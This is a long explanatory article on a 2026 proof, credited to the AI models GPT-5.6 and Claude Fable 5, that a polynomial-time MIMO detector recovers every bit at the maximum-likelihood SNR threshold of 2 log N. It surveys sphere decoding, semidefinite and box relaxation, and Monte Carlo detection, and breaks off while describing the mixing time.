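# The 2026 proof, by GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, that fast MIMO detection can match maximum likelihood

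## The detection problem and what was announced in 2026

MIMO ("multiple-input, multiple-output") detection means recovering the symbols that several antennas sent at the same moment from the noisy mixtures that several other antennas received. In August 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor on leave at Microsoft Research, announced a proof that a simple, fast detector can recover every transmitted bit at essentially the same signal-to-noise ratio as an exhaustive search through all possible messages. The detector is decades old, but this guarantee is new. *Polynomial-Time MIMO Detection at the Maximum-Likelihood Threshold* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) gives the full argument. Papailiopoulos is the paper's only author, and he states in a footnote that two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, proved the results. He also thanks a dozen colleagues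 for conversations and comments. Some reports nevertheless describe a team. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's August press clip, *US Professor Uses AI To Solve Wireless Problem That Stumped Researchers*, credits the work to "researchers" at the university led by Papailiopoulos.

### Why the signals arrive mixed

A radio link with several antennas at each end can carry several streams of symbols at once in the same band, while a link with one antenna at each end carries only one. The University of Illinois describes this technique, MIMO, as a way of multiplying a link's capacity by exploiting multipath propagation, in which radio waves reach a receiver along many routes, some direct and some reflected off walls or the ground. Fifth-generation phone networks depend on MIMO.

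Detection is difficult because each receiving antenna picks up all the transmitting antennas at once. It measures only the sum of their signals, each with a strength and sign that depend on the route it took, plus random noise from the receiver's own electronics.

Papailiopoulos studies an idealised version of this. N transmitting antennas send one bit each, written as +1 or −1, and N receiving antennas take one measurement each. If x* is the vector of transmitted bits and y the vector of measurements, then

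y = √(ρ/N) H x* + w.

H is the channel matrix, an N-by-N table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j gives the strength and sign with which transmitter j comes through at receiver i. The entries of H and of the noise vector w are all independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The transmitted vector x* can be any string of N signs and is not drawn at random.

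The factor √(ρ/N) makes ρ the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the average received signal power per measurement divided by the noise power. Each entry of H x* is the sum of N terms whose average square is 1, so the entry has an average square of N. Multiplying it by √(ρ/N) makes the average square ρ, while the noise has an average square of 1.

The receiver knows y, H and ρ, but not the noise w. Knowing H is a reasonable assumption, because real transmitters send pilot symbols, which the receiver knows in advance and can use to estimate the channel. TU Berlin's *The MIMO Detection Problem*, a textbook chapter, makes the same assumption and treats estimating the channel and message together as a different problem. Without noise, the receiver could find the message by solving N linear equations in N unknowns, since a random Gaussian matrix is invertible with probability one.

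### Cost and maximum likelihood

With noise, the receiver has to ask how well each possible message fits the measurements. The natural score for a candidate x is

f(x) = ‖y − √(ρ/N) H x‖².

The squared residual of x is the sum of the squares of the N differences between what the antennas measured and what they would have measured if the transmitter had sent x and there had been no noise. For the true vector, these differences are exactly the noise, so its squared residual is about N, not zero.

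Maximum-likelihood (ML) detection chooses a candidate x with the smallest f(x) among all 2^N. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the probability density of the measurements given x is proportional to e^(−f(x)/2), so the smallest f(x) gives the highest likelihood. If all 2^N messages are equally likely beforehand, no other detector has a better average chance of getting the whole vector right, which makes ML detection the benchmark. It can still be wrong, since noise can push y closer to what a wrong candidate would have produced, and this happens more often when the signal is weak.

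A two-bit example shows all of this. Take N = 2 and ρ = 2, so that √(ρ/N) = 1. Let H have rows (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.5), chosen for easy arithmetic. The transmitter sends x* = (1, −1), which would arrive as (0.1, −0.5) without noise. The noise is w = (0.2, 0.3), so the receiver measures y = (0.3, −0.2).

| Candidate x | H x | y − H x | Cost f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.9, 0.5) | (−1.6, −0.7) | 3.05 |
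| (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.5) | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.13 |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.1, 0.5) | (0.4, −0.7) | 0.65 |
| (−1, −1) | (−1.9, −0.5) | (2.2, 0.3) | 4.93 |

ML detection returns (1, −1), which has the lowest cost, 0.13, and is correct. The second-lowest cost belongs to (−1, 1), which has both bits wrong. The two columns of H, (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.5), point in similar directions, so reversing both bits changes the received signal only slightly. Correcting only one bit of (−1, 1) raises the cost sharply, to 3.05 or 4.93. A search that changed one bit at a time and accepted only improvements would therefore get stuck at (−1, 1).

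An obvious shortcut is to solve the two equations without restricting the unknowns to ±1, then keep only the signs. Here the solution is (0.66, −0.4), which correctly rounds to (1, −1). But solving the equations magnifies the noise. If the noise had been (0.4, 0.55), the receiver would have measured (0.5, 0.05) and the solution would have been (0.41, 0.1), which rounds to (1, 1) and gets the second bit wrong. The four squared distances would have been about 2.16, 0.46, 0.56 and 6.06, in the order of the table, so ML detection would still have returned the right answer, though narrowly.

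The trouble with ML detection is the number of candidates, which doubles with every extra bit. The last column below is calculated for a machine that checks a billion candidates per second, and N³ is included for comparison.

| N | Candidates, 2^N | N³ | Time for exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 1 microsecond |
| 20 | about 1 million | 8,000 | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 64,000 | 18 minutes |
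| 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 262,144 | 585 years |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 1,000,000 | 40 trillion years |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of N, such as N³. Exhaustive search does not run in polynomial time, and in practical systems it becomes infeasible at smaller N than the table suggests, because their symbols carry more than one bit. In TU Berlin's example, a 5G base station that receives four streams of 256-valued symbols has about 4.3 billion candidates for a single slot in the time-frequency grid, and it must process thousands of such slots in each burst. For a frame of 1,000 four-valued symbols, TU Berlin's *ML Detection* puts the number of candidates at 4^1000, which has 603 digits.

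### All of the bits, or most of them

Papailiopoulos's theorem concerns exact recovery, meaning the detector must get all N bits right at once. Engineers more often quote the bit error rate, the fraction of bits that come out wrong. If each of 1,000 bits independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the bit error rate is only 0.1%, but the chance that the whole vector is right is about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, the chance of error for each bit has to fall to about one in 100,000.

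The best detector can also depend on which error rate is being minimised. ML detection minimises the probability of any error in the vector, and TU Berlin warns against the common assumption that it also minimises the bit error rate. To minimise the bit error rate, a detector has to compare, for each position separately, the total probability of all the candidates with +1 there against the total for −1. In the two-bit example, if all four messages were equally likely beforehand, the weights e^(−f(x)/2) give (1, −1) a probability of 48%, (−1, 1) 37%, (1, 1) 11% and (−1, −1) 4%. The first bit is then +1 with probability 59% and the second is −1 with probability 52%. Both methods return the same answer here, though it is not very reliable at such a low SNR. When the signal is strong, the two methods are practically indistinguishable.

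The bits in this problem are uncoded, meaning that every one of the 2^N sign vectors is a legal message. Real systems usually add redundancy through an error-correcting code, so that only some vectors are legal and the receiver can use the code to correct errors. The capacity of a coded channel is the highest rate at which information can get through with a vanishing chance of error, and Emre Telatar's 1999 paper on multi-antenna capacity is the classic reference. With coding, a positive rate is possible at a constant SNR, however large the system, but without it the SNR has to rise with N for the receiver to recover the whole vector, because each added bit is another chance for an error. Papailiopoulos describes his question as deliberately uncoded, and his theorem does not address how much data a MIMO link can carry.

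### Hard in the worst case, open for random channels

For a long time there was good reason to doubt that any fast method could match exhaustive search. In 1989 Sergio Verdú proved that optimum multiuser detection is NP-hard. In that problem, a base station has to separate the signals of many users transmitting at once in the same band. The users correspond to the antennas in MIMO detection, and the function to be minimised has the same form. A polynomial-time algorithm for every instance of an NP-hard problem would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. NP includes thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems.

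A construction simpler than a full hardness proof for realistic channels shows where the difficulty can come from. Let the first row of H be a list of whole numbers, and let every other row and y be zero. The squared distance between y and Hx is then proportional to the square of the sum of the listed numbers, each with a plus or minus sign set by x. It equals zero only if those signs split the list into two groups with the same total. For example, the list 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 splits into 3 + 2 and 2 + 1 + 1 + 1. For long lists of large numbers, deciding whether such a split exists is a standard NP-hard problem. A detector that always minimized the distance in polynomial time would solve it.

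Nobody has proved that every detection algorithm must take exponential time on some inputs, although 量子位's *GPT-5.6和Fable联手，解决了一道悬了25年的数学难题* (2026), a report of 9 August from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes Verdú's NP-hardness result that way. Even the weaker claim, that no polynomial-time algorithm handles all inputs, depends on P ≠ NP, which was still a conjecture in November, when the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote about proofs of its algebraic counterpart in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The exponential claim relies on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which certain problems cannot be solved much faster than in exponential time. That assumption is now in dispute too, because OpenAI announced in October that an AI system had refuted it, as Kowal (2026) reported in *30-letnia hipoteza do kosza?*.

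For MIMO detection, the more important limit on Verdú's result is that it covers arbitrary channel matrices and measurements. It shows that some inputs are hard, assuming P ≠ NP, but the one in the partition example has to be designed. A channel matrix with independent Gaussian entries will never have all but one of its rows equal to zero, and the measurements in the model come from a real message plus random noise. As 量子位 points out, nobody builds a wireless channel to defeat the receiver. Random channels could still be hard, because an algorithm that fails on contrived inputs might also fail on typical ones, and worst-case theory cannot determine whether it does.

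Papailiopoulos asked whether, in the average case with a Gaussian channel and Gaussian noise, a polynomial-time detector can recover the whole word at the SNR where exhaustive search first succeeds.

In the theorem, success "with probability tending to one" means that the chance of any wrong bit, over the random draw of H and w, shrinks towards zero as N grows. No detector is certain to be right at any finite SNR, because the noise could be enormous. The phrase alone doesn't give a failure rate for a system with 64 antennas.

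The proof also uses the notation o(N), read "little-o of N", for any quantity that becomes negligible as a fraction of N, such as √N. A detector that makes √N errors gets 100 bits wrong out of 10,000 (1%), or 1,000 out of a million (0.1%). As N grows, its error rate goes to zero but its number of errors goes to infinity. A detector with o(N) errors can therefore have a bit error rate near zero and still never recover a whole word. The same notation applies to the SNR. The SNR at which a detector "first succeeds" means the leading term, without corrections that become negligible beside it. For exhaustive search, that term is 2 log N, with the natural logarithm.

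## The signal strength at which exhaustive search succeeds

The term 2 log N comes from comparing the transmitted vector with its nearest neighbours, the N vectors that differ from it in exactly one bit. ML detection fails if any neighbour has a higher likelihood than the transmitted vector, so the threshold depends on how probable this is for each neighbour and on the number of neighbours.

### One wrong bit

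Suppose that every transmitted bit is +1. Nothing is lost by this, because reversing the sign of a column of H leaves its Gaussian distribution unchanged, which makes every message equally hard to detect. At the true vector the residual is just the noise w. Flipping bit i adds 2√(ρ/N) h_i to it, where h_i is column i of H, so the cost changes by

‖w + 2√(ρ/N) h_i‖² − ‖w‖² = 4(ρ/N)‖h_i‖² + 4√(ρ/N) h_i·w.

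The first term on the right is the penalty for the wrong bit and is always positive. A column of N standard Gaussian entries has a squared length close to N, so the penalty is about 4ρ. The second term can have either sign. Since w has length about √N, its inner product with h_i is about √N times a standard Gaussian variable g. The total change is therefore about 4ρ + 4√ρ g, which is negative when g is below −√ρ. This happens with probability Q(√ρ), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t.

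The same quantity appears if someone tells the receiver every bit except one. The receiver then compares only two candidates, the truth and one neighbour, and picks the wrong one with probability Q(√ρ). In *A simple bound on the BER of the MAP decoder*, Thrampoulidis, Zadik and Polyanskiy (2019) used this probability as a lower bound on the bit error rate of ML detection and proved an upper bound that is close to it at high SNR. ML detection therefore loses little at high SNR by not knowing the other bits. But they held the SNR fixed as N grew, and at a fixed SNR the number of wrong bits grows in proportion to N.

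To recover the whole vector, the SNR has to rise until N Q(√ρ), the expected number of better neighbours, is small. For large t, Q(t) is close to e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)). Setting N Q(√ρ) equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives

ρ = 2 log N − log(2πρ).

On the right, ρ appears only inside a logarithm, so a rough value will do there. Putting in 2 log N turns log(2πρ) into log log N + log 4π, and the result is

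ρ = 2 log N − log log N + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a quantity that stays bounded as N grows. Here it approaches −log 4π, or about −2.5.

| N | 2 log N | Expected better neighbours at ρ = 2 log N | ρ at which N Q(√ρ) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8.3 (9.2 dB) | 0.13 | 4.6 (6.7 dB) |
| 1,024 | 13.9 (11.4 dB) | 0.10 | 9.6 (9.8 dB) |
| 1,000,000 | 27.6 (14.4 dB) | 0.07 | 22.6 (13.5 dB) |

The last two columns ignore the variation in the lengths of the columns of H, which matters most at N = 64.

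The threshold rises slowly, since doubling the number of antennas adds about 1.4 to ρ, and going from 64 antennas to a million multiplies it by 3.3. But the lower-order terms are significant at practical sizes. With 64 antennas, the expected number of better neighbours falls to one at an SNR slightly more than half of 2 log N.

When ρ is exactly 2 log N, the expected number shrinks only like 1/√(4π log N), so it would not fall below 0.01 until N had about 346 digits. A small increase in power reduces it much faster. At N = 1,024, raising ρ from 13.9 to 18.9, or about 1.3 dB, brings it below 0.01.

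### Several wrong bits

Only N of the 2^N − 1 wrong candidates are neighbours, and the rest have two or more wrong bits. Papailiopoulos extends the count to them. If k bits are wrong, the sum of the k corresponding columns has a squared length of about Nk. The penalty is then 4ρk, and the noise term is about 4√(ρk) g. The noise outweighs the penalty only if g falls below −√(ρk), which has probability Q(√(ρk)).

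There are about N^k/k! ways to choose the k wrong bits. Write ρ = c log N, so that c measures the SNR on the scale of the threshold. Apart from a constant factor, the tail probability is then N^(−ck/2)/√(k log N), and the expected number of better vectors with k wrong bits is about

N^(k(1 − c/2)) / (k! √(k log N)).

If c is less than 2, the power of N is positive and the count grows with N, even for k = 1. If c is greater than 2, the power is negative, and it becomes more negative with each wrong bit. For a million antennas, the expected number of better neighbours is about 100 at c = 1 and about 0.00006 at c = 3. At c = 2 the powers of N cancel for every k, leaving 1/(k! √(k log N)). The sum of this over all k still goes to zero, but only as fast as 1/√(log N).

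There is also a geometric reason why single bits set the threshold. The change in cost from flipping a group of bits equals the sum of the changes from flipping each one alone, plus 8ρ/N times the sum of the inner products between pairs of their columns. If the columns were exactly perpendicular, the extra term would vanish, and flipping a group of correct bits could lower the cost only if flipping one of them alone did. In the two-bit example, the columns are nearly parallel, so the effects of two wrong bits largely cancel. Two columns of a large Gaussian matrix have an inner product of order √N, while their squared lengths are about N, so such cancellations are rare in small groups. This argument fails for large groups because they contain too many pairs. The estimate Q(√(ρk)) also becomes unreliable, because there are so many large groups that some will have a column sum much shorter than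 is typical.

### What earlier work had established

Hansen, Hassibi and colleagues (2009), in *Near-Optimal Detection in MIMO Systems using Gibbs Sampling*, dealt with the large groups as well. They were studying a randomised search for the ML solution and wanted to know the SNR range in which that solution is the right answer. Their model is the same as Papailiopoulos's. Averaging over both the channel and the noise, they showed that a given vector with k wrong bits beats the truth with probability at most

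(1 + ρk/N)^(−N/2).

They then applied the union bound, the rule that the chance of any of several bad events is at most the sum of their chances. For k = 1, the sum over all N neighbours is about N e^(−ρ/2), which gives the 2 log N scale. When k is a fixed fraction of N, the number of candidates is exponential in N, but the bound on each candidate's chance shrinks faster than that number grows once the SNR grows with N. For N = 1,024, ρ = 2 log N and half the bits wrong, there are about 10^306 such vectors, each with a chance below 10^(−460) of beating the true vector.

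Hansen and colleagues concluded from this that the error probability of ML detection vanishes when ρ exceeds 2 log N. They gave only a sketch, explaining in a footnote that they lacked space. In *Optimized Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Signal Detection in MIMO Systems* (2013), Hassibi, Hansen and colleagues restated the condition more carefully as ρ > 2 log N + f(N), where f(N) can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly.

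Their method needs that margin because, at exactly 2 log N, the one-bit term N e^(−ρ/2) stays at 1 as N grows. The exponential bound leaves out the factor 1/√(2πρ) in the Gaussian tail, which would make the term shrink. Papailiopoulos's theorem removes the margin indirectly, by showing that his fast detector succeeds at every ρ from 2 log N upwards. When all messages are equally likely, ML detection can't have a higher error probability than that detector, so it succeeds there too.

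Neither of the earlier papers proved that ML detection fails below this scale. A union bound gives only an upper bound on the probability of failure, which is uninformative once it exceeds 1. A large expected number of better neighbours doesn't prove that failure is likely either, because every comparison involves the same noise vector. For example, suppose all N neighbours beat the truth together with probability 1/√N, and otherwise none did. The expected number of better neighbours would be √N, which grows without limit, but for large N almost every transmission would have none.

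### Why ML detection fails below the threshold

Papailiopoulos rules out this kind of bunching. Let s_N be any sequence that grows without limit but more slowly than log N, such as √(log N). The second part of his main theorem covers every positive ρ up to

ρ₀ = 2 log N − log log N − s_N.

In that range, with probability tending to one, some neighbour has a strictly lower cost than the transmitted vector. Such a result, which shows failure on the other side of a threshold, is called a converse.

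The proof starts from the cost formula for a single flipped bit. A quarter of the change in cost is

T_i = (ρ/N)‖h_i‖² + √(ρ/N) h_i·w,

and a negative T_i for any i means that the truth does not have the lowest cost. ML detection may then return that neighbour or some other vector with a still lower cost, but either way it is wrong. It is enough to study the top of the range, ρ = ρ₀. Dividing T_i by √ρ leaves a fixed noise term plus a positive term proportional to √ρ, so if T_i is negative at ρ₀ it stays negative at every lower SNR with the same channel and noise.

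Next, hold the noise vector fixed and look at one column. Its component along the noise direction, g = h_i·w/‖w‖, is a standard Gaussian variable, and T_i is negative exactly when

g < −√(ρ₀/N) ‖h_i‖²/‖w‖.

If both squared lengths were exactly N, the right-hand side would be −√ρ₀. Papailiopoulos allows for a squared noise length as small as (1 − N^(−1/4))N and a squared column length as large as (1 + N^(−1/4))N. With those allowances, T_i is certain to be negative, once N is large enough, if g lands in the interval

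from −(1 + 5N^(−1/4))√ρ₀ − 1/√ρ₀ to −(1 + 5N^(−1/4))√ρ₀.

The interval starts just beyond −√ρ₀ and extends a further 1/√ρ₀ into the tail. Over that distance the Gaussian density falls by a factor of about e. The probability of landing in the interval is at least its width times the lowest density within it, which comes to about

e^(−1) φ(√ρ₀)/√ρ₀,

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The whole tail Q(√ρ₀) is about φ(√ρ₀)/√ρ₀, so this simple estimate keeps about 37% of it. Losing a constant factor does no harm here. Losing the factor 1/√ρ₀ would, since it produces the −log log N in the boundary.

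Papailiopoulos avoids having to describe how g depends on the length of its column by subtracting the entire probability that the column is too long, which is at most 2e^(−√N/8). For very large N, this bound is tiny compared with the probability of landing in the interval, which is at least of order 1/(N√(log N)). At N = 1,024, the bound is about 0.04, much larger than the probability from which he subtracts it. The proof therefore gives no useful failure bound at that size, although the counting estimate still does.

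The final step brings in all N columns. The numbers T_1, …, T_N depend on one another because they share w, but once w is fixed, each depends only on its own column, and the columns are independent. If each T_i has probability p of being negative, the chance that none is negative is

(1 − p)^N ≤ e^(−Np).

The interval estimate implies that Np is at least about e^(−1) e^(s_N/2)/√(4π), which grows without limit because s_N does. For example, when N is very large and s_N is 10, Np is at least about 15, and the chance of finding no better neighbour is at most about 2 in 10 million.

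The imagined bunching does not occur here. A Gaussian column has no preferred direction, so the noise affects p only through its length, which hardly varies from one transmission to the next. Papailiopoulos adds another term of at most 2e^(−√N/8) to cover the rare case of an unusually short noise vector.

### No other detector does better

The converse is stated for ML detection, but an appendix to the paper extends it to every detector with a standard argument. If the transmitter picks one of the 2^N messages uniformly at random, no detector has a higher chance of being right than ML detection. Below the threshold, ML detection's chance of being right tends to zero, so every other detector's does too. Since this chance is an average over the messages, each detector must be nearly always wrong on at least one of them.

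This minimax result limits the worst-case error of the best possible detector, even when detectors can use unlimited computing time and make random choices. It has to refer to the worst message or to the average over messages, because a detector that ignores the antennas and always returns all +1s is correct at any SNR when the transmitter sends that vector.

### What "first-order" leaves open

Exact recovery is proved possible from 2 log N upwards and impossible up to 2 log N − log log N − s_N, which leaves a gap of log log N + s_N. The gap shrinks to zero as a fraction of 2 log N, so 2 log N is the first-order threshold. But this fraction shrinks slowly. Leaving out s_N, it is 14% for N = 1,024, 10% for N = 1,000,000 and still about 1% for N = 10^100.

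The counting argument suggests that the change from failure to success inside the gap happens around ρ = 2 log N − log log N. When ρ equals this value plus a constant, the expected number of better neighbours is also a constant, so the chance of recovery should lie strictly between zero and one. As ρ rises further, that chance should approach one well before ρ reaches 2 log N. Papailiopoulos doesn't claim to have proved this.

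For a different detector, the whole transition is known. Hu and Lu (2020), in *The Limiting Poisson Law of Massive MIMO Detection with Box Relaxation*, analysed a method that minimises the same cost with each unknown free to take any value between −1 and 1, then keeps only the signs. Converted to the notation used here, their result for equal numbers of transmitting and receiving antennas is that when

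ρ = 4 log N − 2 log log N − 2 log 4π + 4x,

the chance of recovering every bit tends to e^(−e^(−x)). For large N, raising that chance from 10% to 90% takes an increase of about 12 in ρ, whatever the value of N. If the better neighbours of the true vector behave as the counting argument suggests, the corresponding increase for ML detection would be about 6, centred near 2 log N − log log N.

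## Earlier fast methods and where each fell short

Engineers had many fast detectors before 2026, and some performed nearly as well as ML detection in simulations. But no one had proved that any of them recovers every bit in the square Gaussian model at an SNR near 2 log N. The closest theorem, for box relaxation, required twice that SNR.

### Sphere decoding and the "25 years"

The full headline of the University of Wisconsin-Madison clip ends "For 25 Years". The clip gives no starting date, but the count fits November 2001, when Hassibi and Vikalo (2001), in *On the expected complexity of sphere decoding*, asked how long exact ML detection takes on average over random channels and noise, rather than in the worst case. The figure is approximate, since Verdú's hardness result is twelve years older and the 2 log N condition dates from 2009, but the average-case question was open throughout.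 In *Non–Asymptotic Performance Analysis of the Semidefinite Relaxation Detector in Digital Communications*, So (2010) noted that nobody knew whether an efficient algorithm could find the ML solution even for Gaussian channel matrices.

The sphere decoder finds an ML solution without checking all 2^N candidates. It uses a search method that Ulrich Fincke and Michael Pohst published in 1985. The decoder first rotates the measurements so that the channel matrix becomes triangular, with zeros below the diagonal. Rotation preserves lengths, so each candidate's total squared error stays the same. The last equation now contains only the last bit, the one above it only the last two, and so on. The decoder can therefore choose bits from the last to the first, adding one equation's squared error to a running total each time. Squared errors are never negative, so once the total exceeds a chosen limit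 r², the decoder can discard every candidate that shares those bits. It is called a sphere decoder because the remaining candidates are those whose noiseless signals lie within a sphere of radius r around the measurements.

The channel in the two-bit example, with rows (1, 0.9) and (0, 0.5), is already triangular, and the measurements were (0.3, −0.2). With r² = 0.4, setting the second bit to +1 gives a squared error of 0.49 in the last equation, which exceeds r² and rules out both (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Setting it to −1 gives 0.09. The first equation then adds 0.04 for (1, −1) and 4.84 for (−1, −1), so only (1, −1) remains, with a total squared error of 0.13.

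If the sphere is empty, the decoder enlarges it and starts again. If it holds several candidates, the one that best fits the received signal is an ML solution. The decoder therefore always gives the same answer as exhaustive search, but its running time is uncertain. Hassibi and Vikalo found a formula for the average running time and reported that it was polynomial over a wide range of noise levels, "in fact often sub-cubic". They concluded that receivers could perform ML detection in real time. Their journal version, *On the sphere-decoding algorithm I. Expected complexity* (2005), replaces that phrase with "often roughly cubic".

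In *An exponential lower bound on the expected complexity of sphere decoding*, Jaldén and Ottersten (2004) agreed that the sphere decoder is competitive with polynomial-time algorithms on problems of moderate size, but called it "a misconception" that its average running time grows polynomially. Their 2005 journal paper, *On the complexity of sphere decoding in digital communications*, developed the analysis and showed that the average running time is exponential in N at every fixed SNR.

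The reason is the size of the sphere. The true vector's squared distance from the received signal is about N, so r² has to be about that large or the sphere will usually miss the true vector. But after the decoder has chosen only k bits, the noise has added only about k to the squared distance. Wrong bits can add roughly another N − k before the decoder rejects them, so near the start of the search it keeps most wrong choices.

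A short calculation shows how many. Averaged over all 2^k ways of choosing the first k bits, and over the channel and noise, the running total is k(1 + 2ρk/N), which is at most k(1 + 2ρ). If k is no more than N/(4ρ + 2), this average is at most N/2, so on average no more than half of the choices can exceed a limit of N. At least half of the 2, 4, 8, … choices at successive levels therefore survive. Adding them up, and ignoring the rounding of k to a whole number, gives at least

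2^(N/(4ρ+2)) − 1

partial vectors. Papailiopoulos gives this same bound as the form that Jaldén and Ottersten's result takes in his model.

| N | Bound at ρ = 10 (10 dB) | Bound at ρ = 2 log N | N³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 262,144 |
| 1,024 | 22 million | 230,000 | 1.1 billion |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10^71 | 6 × 10^39 | 10^12 |

The table makes it easier to see how both pairs of researchers could be right. At 10 dB the bound doesn't overtake N³ until N is about 1,300, far beyond any antenna array of 2001. (The actual running time may be well above the bound, so the real crossing could come earlier.)

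Exact recovery, however, needs an SNR that rises with N. When ρ grows in proportion to log N, the exponent becomes a constant times N/log N, so the complexity grows more slowly than an exponential in N but faster than any power of N. The sphere decoder, though successful on small systems, therefore doesn't run in polynomial time at the threshold. Its slowness doesn't rule out a polynomial-time detector, because the bound applies to only one way of searching.

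Exact search can be fast when the channel has a special structure. Papailiopoulos cites a 2003 algorithm by Ejaz Khan and Dirk Slock that runs in polynomial time if the rank of the received signal stays fixed as the number of bits grows. He and George Karystinos proved a similar result in 2010 for a related problem in which the receiver doesn't know the channel. In a square Gaussian system the rank is N, so neither method runs in polynomial time.

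### Semidefinite relaxation

Another approach is to enlarge the set of candidates until the minimisation becomes easy, then turn the answer back into signs. Semidefinite relaxation does this by replacing each sign with a unit vector. When expanded, the objective contains products of two signs and terms with a single sign. Multiplying the measurements by an extra sign turns the single-sign terms into products too, and the relaxation replaces each product with the inner product of the corresponding unit vectors. The new problem is convex, so every local minimum is global, and standard solvers can reach any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

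If the optimal vectors all lie along one line, their directions give an ML solution, and the relaxation is called exact. Otherwise, the receiver has to round them to signs, usually at random and several times, and keep the best result.

One of So's worst-case examples shows how the relaxation can fail. A two-by-two channel gives the cost (1 + x₁ + x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1. The three terms can't add up to zero, so the lowest cost is 1. The relaxation replaces them with unit vectors, which add up to zero when they lie in a plane 120 degrees apart. The relaxed problem therefore has a minimum of 0, and its solution doesn't identify a particular message.

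For random channels, Mikalai Kisialiou and Zhi-Quan Luo proved two results that hold with probability tending to one. When the SNR is low enough, the detector's answer has an objective value within a constant factor of the minimum, and when the SNR is high enough, the relaxation is exact. Anthony Man-Cho So sharpened both results for finite systems and acknowledged their limits.

So's low-SNR guarantee for binary symbols applies below about −17 dB with equal numbers of antennas, where he remarks that reliable communication is almost impossible. A referee pointed out that when the SNR is sufficiently low, every detector comes within some constant factor of the minimum, because noise makes up nearly all of the ML objective. So's factor is smaller than this universal one, but a low objective value does not indicate correct bits at an SNR where the ML solution itself is usually wrong.

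At high SNR, So proved that the relaxation is exact, with probability exponentially close to one, when ρ is at least e^16 times the number of bits. For 64 bits that is about 570 million, or 87.5 dB, compared with 9.2 dB for 2 log N. He also observed that under Kisialiou and Luo's high-SNR condition, solving the equations and keeping the signs would succeed too, so their theorem is no reason to prefer the relaxation.

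The constant is huge partly because the estimates are rough. So's argument works if √(ρ/N) times the smallest eigenvalue of HᵀH exceeds the largest inner product between the noise and any column of H. Using typical values for large systems in that condition lowers the required ρ to about 136 log N. But this figure applies to So's channel, where H has complex entries. Each complex measurement supplies two real ones, so a system with equal numbers of antennas has twice as many real equations as unknown bits. In the square real model, the smallest eigenvalue is only about 1/N, and the same condition would require ρ to be of order N⁴ log N. The relaxation may well be exact at much lower SNRs, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

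Jaldén and Ottersten (2006), in *The Diversity Order of the Semidefinite Relaxation Detector*, studied a different limit, in which the number of antennas is fixed and the SNR ρ goes to infinity. They showed that with m receiving antennas in a real Gaussian channel, the error probability of the relaxation falls like ρ^(−m/2), the same power as for ML detection. With four antennas, raising a high SNR tenfold cuts the error probability about a hundredfold. The result does not show how the constant in front of ρ^(−m/2) depends on m, which is what matters when the system grows and the SNR rises only logarithmically.

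Later authors found explicit conditions on a given channel and noise vector under which versions of the relaxation are exact. According to Papailiopoulos, none of this work gives exact recovery at any multiple of log N in the square real model.

### Box relaxation and the missing 3 dB

Box relaxation, which lets each unknown range from −1 to 1 before rounding, is simpler and has the strongest guarantee of the earlier fast methods. Before 2020, researchers including Christos Thrampoulidis, Weiyu Xu and Babak Hassibi analyzed it with the SNR fixed as N grew, and predicted its fraction of wrong bits very accurately.

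Hu and Lu let the SNR grow with N and studied the number of wrong bits instead of the fraction. They showed that near the threshold this number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual law for counts of rare, nearly independent events. In the square model, its mean is about N Q(√(ρ/2)) at high SNR. Their simulations, with 10,000 trials for each size, matched the Poisson law closely even at N = 200.

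The corresponding term for ML detection is N Q(√ρ). Box relaxation therefore behaves as if the SNR were half its actual value, so its first-order threshold is 4 log N instead of 2 log N.

The half is lost because the box fixes only about half of the unknowns. Suppose all the transmitted bits are +1. Without the box, the noise would push about half of the unknowns above 1 and the other half below it. The box holds the first half at exactly 1, the correct value. The other N/2 can move freely, and fitting them uses up N/2 of the N measurements, which leaves only half to average out the noise in any one unknown. Solving the equations without the box leaves N free unknowns and no spare measurements, which is why that shortcut magnifies the noise so badly. A receiver given every bit but one would have almost all N measurements to spare, and its error probability is Q(√ρ).

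A factor of two in SNR is 3 dB, so box relaxation needs twice the transmit power of ML detection. The factor does not shrink as systems grow. For 1,024 antennas, the expected number of errors falls to one at ρ = 19.2 for box relaxation, against 9.6 in the corresponding count for ML detection. Extra receiving antennas reduce the penalty. With δ measurements per bit, Hu and Lu's threshold for ρ is 2 log N/(δ − 1/2), while the one-bit count for ML detection gives 2 log N/δ. At δ = 2 the penalty falls to a factor of 4/3, or 1.2 dB. At δ = 1/2 or below, box relaxation fails even without noise.

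Papailiopoulos knows of no other earlier theorem that gives polynomial-time exact recovery at logarithmic SNR in his model. Box relaxation fails below 4 log N, so a better analysis of the same detector could not have closed the gap. At ρ = 2 log N, the formula for the mean predicts about 100 wrong bits in a million, while exact recovery allows none.

### Monte Carlo detection

The randomised search that Hansen and colleagues studied is a random walk through the candidates. In the version that Hassibi and colleagues analysed, the detector picks one position in the vector at random and computes the objective f with +1 and with −1 there. It then chooses between the two values with probabilities proportional to e^(−f/(2α²)). It repeats this process and records the vector with the lowest f so far. Each step takes about 2N multiplications and additions.

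Over many steps, the share of time the walk spends at each candidate x approaches a value proportional to e^(−f(x)/(2α²)). These shares form the walk's stationary distribution, and the mixing time is the number of steps needed to get close to it from any starting point.

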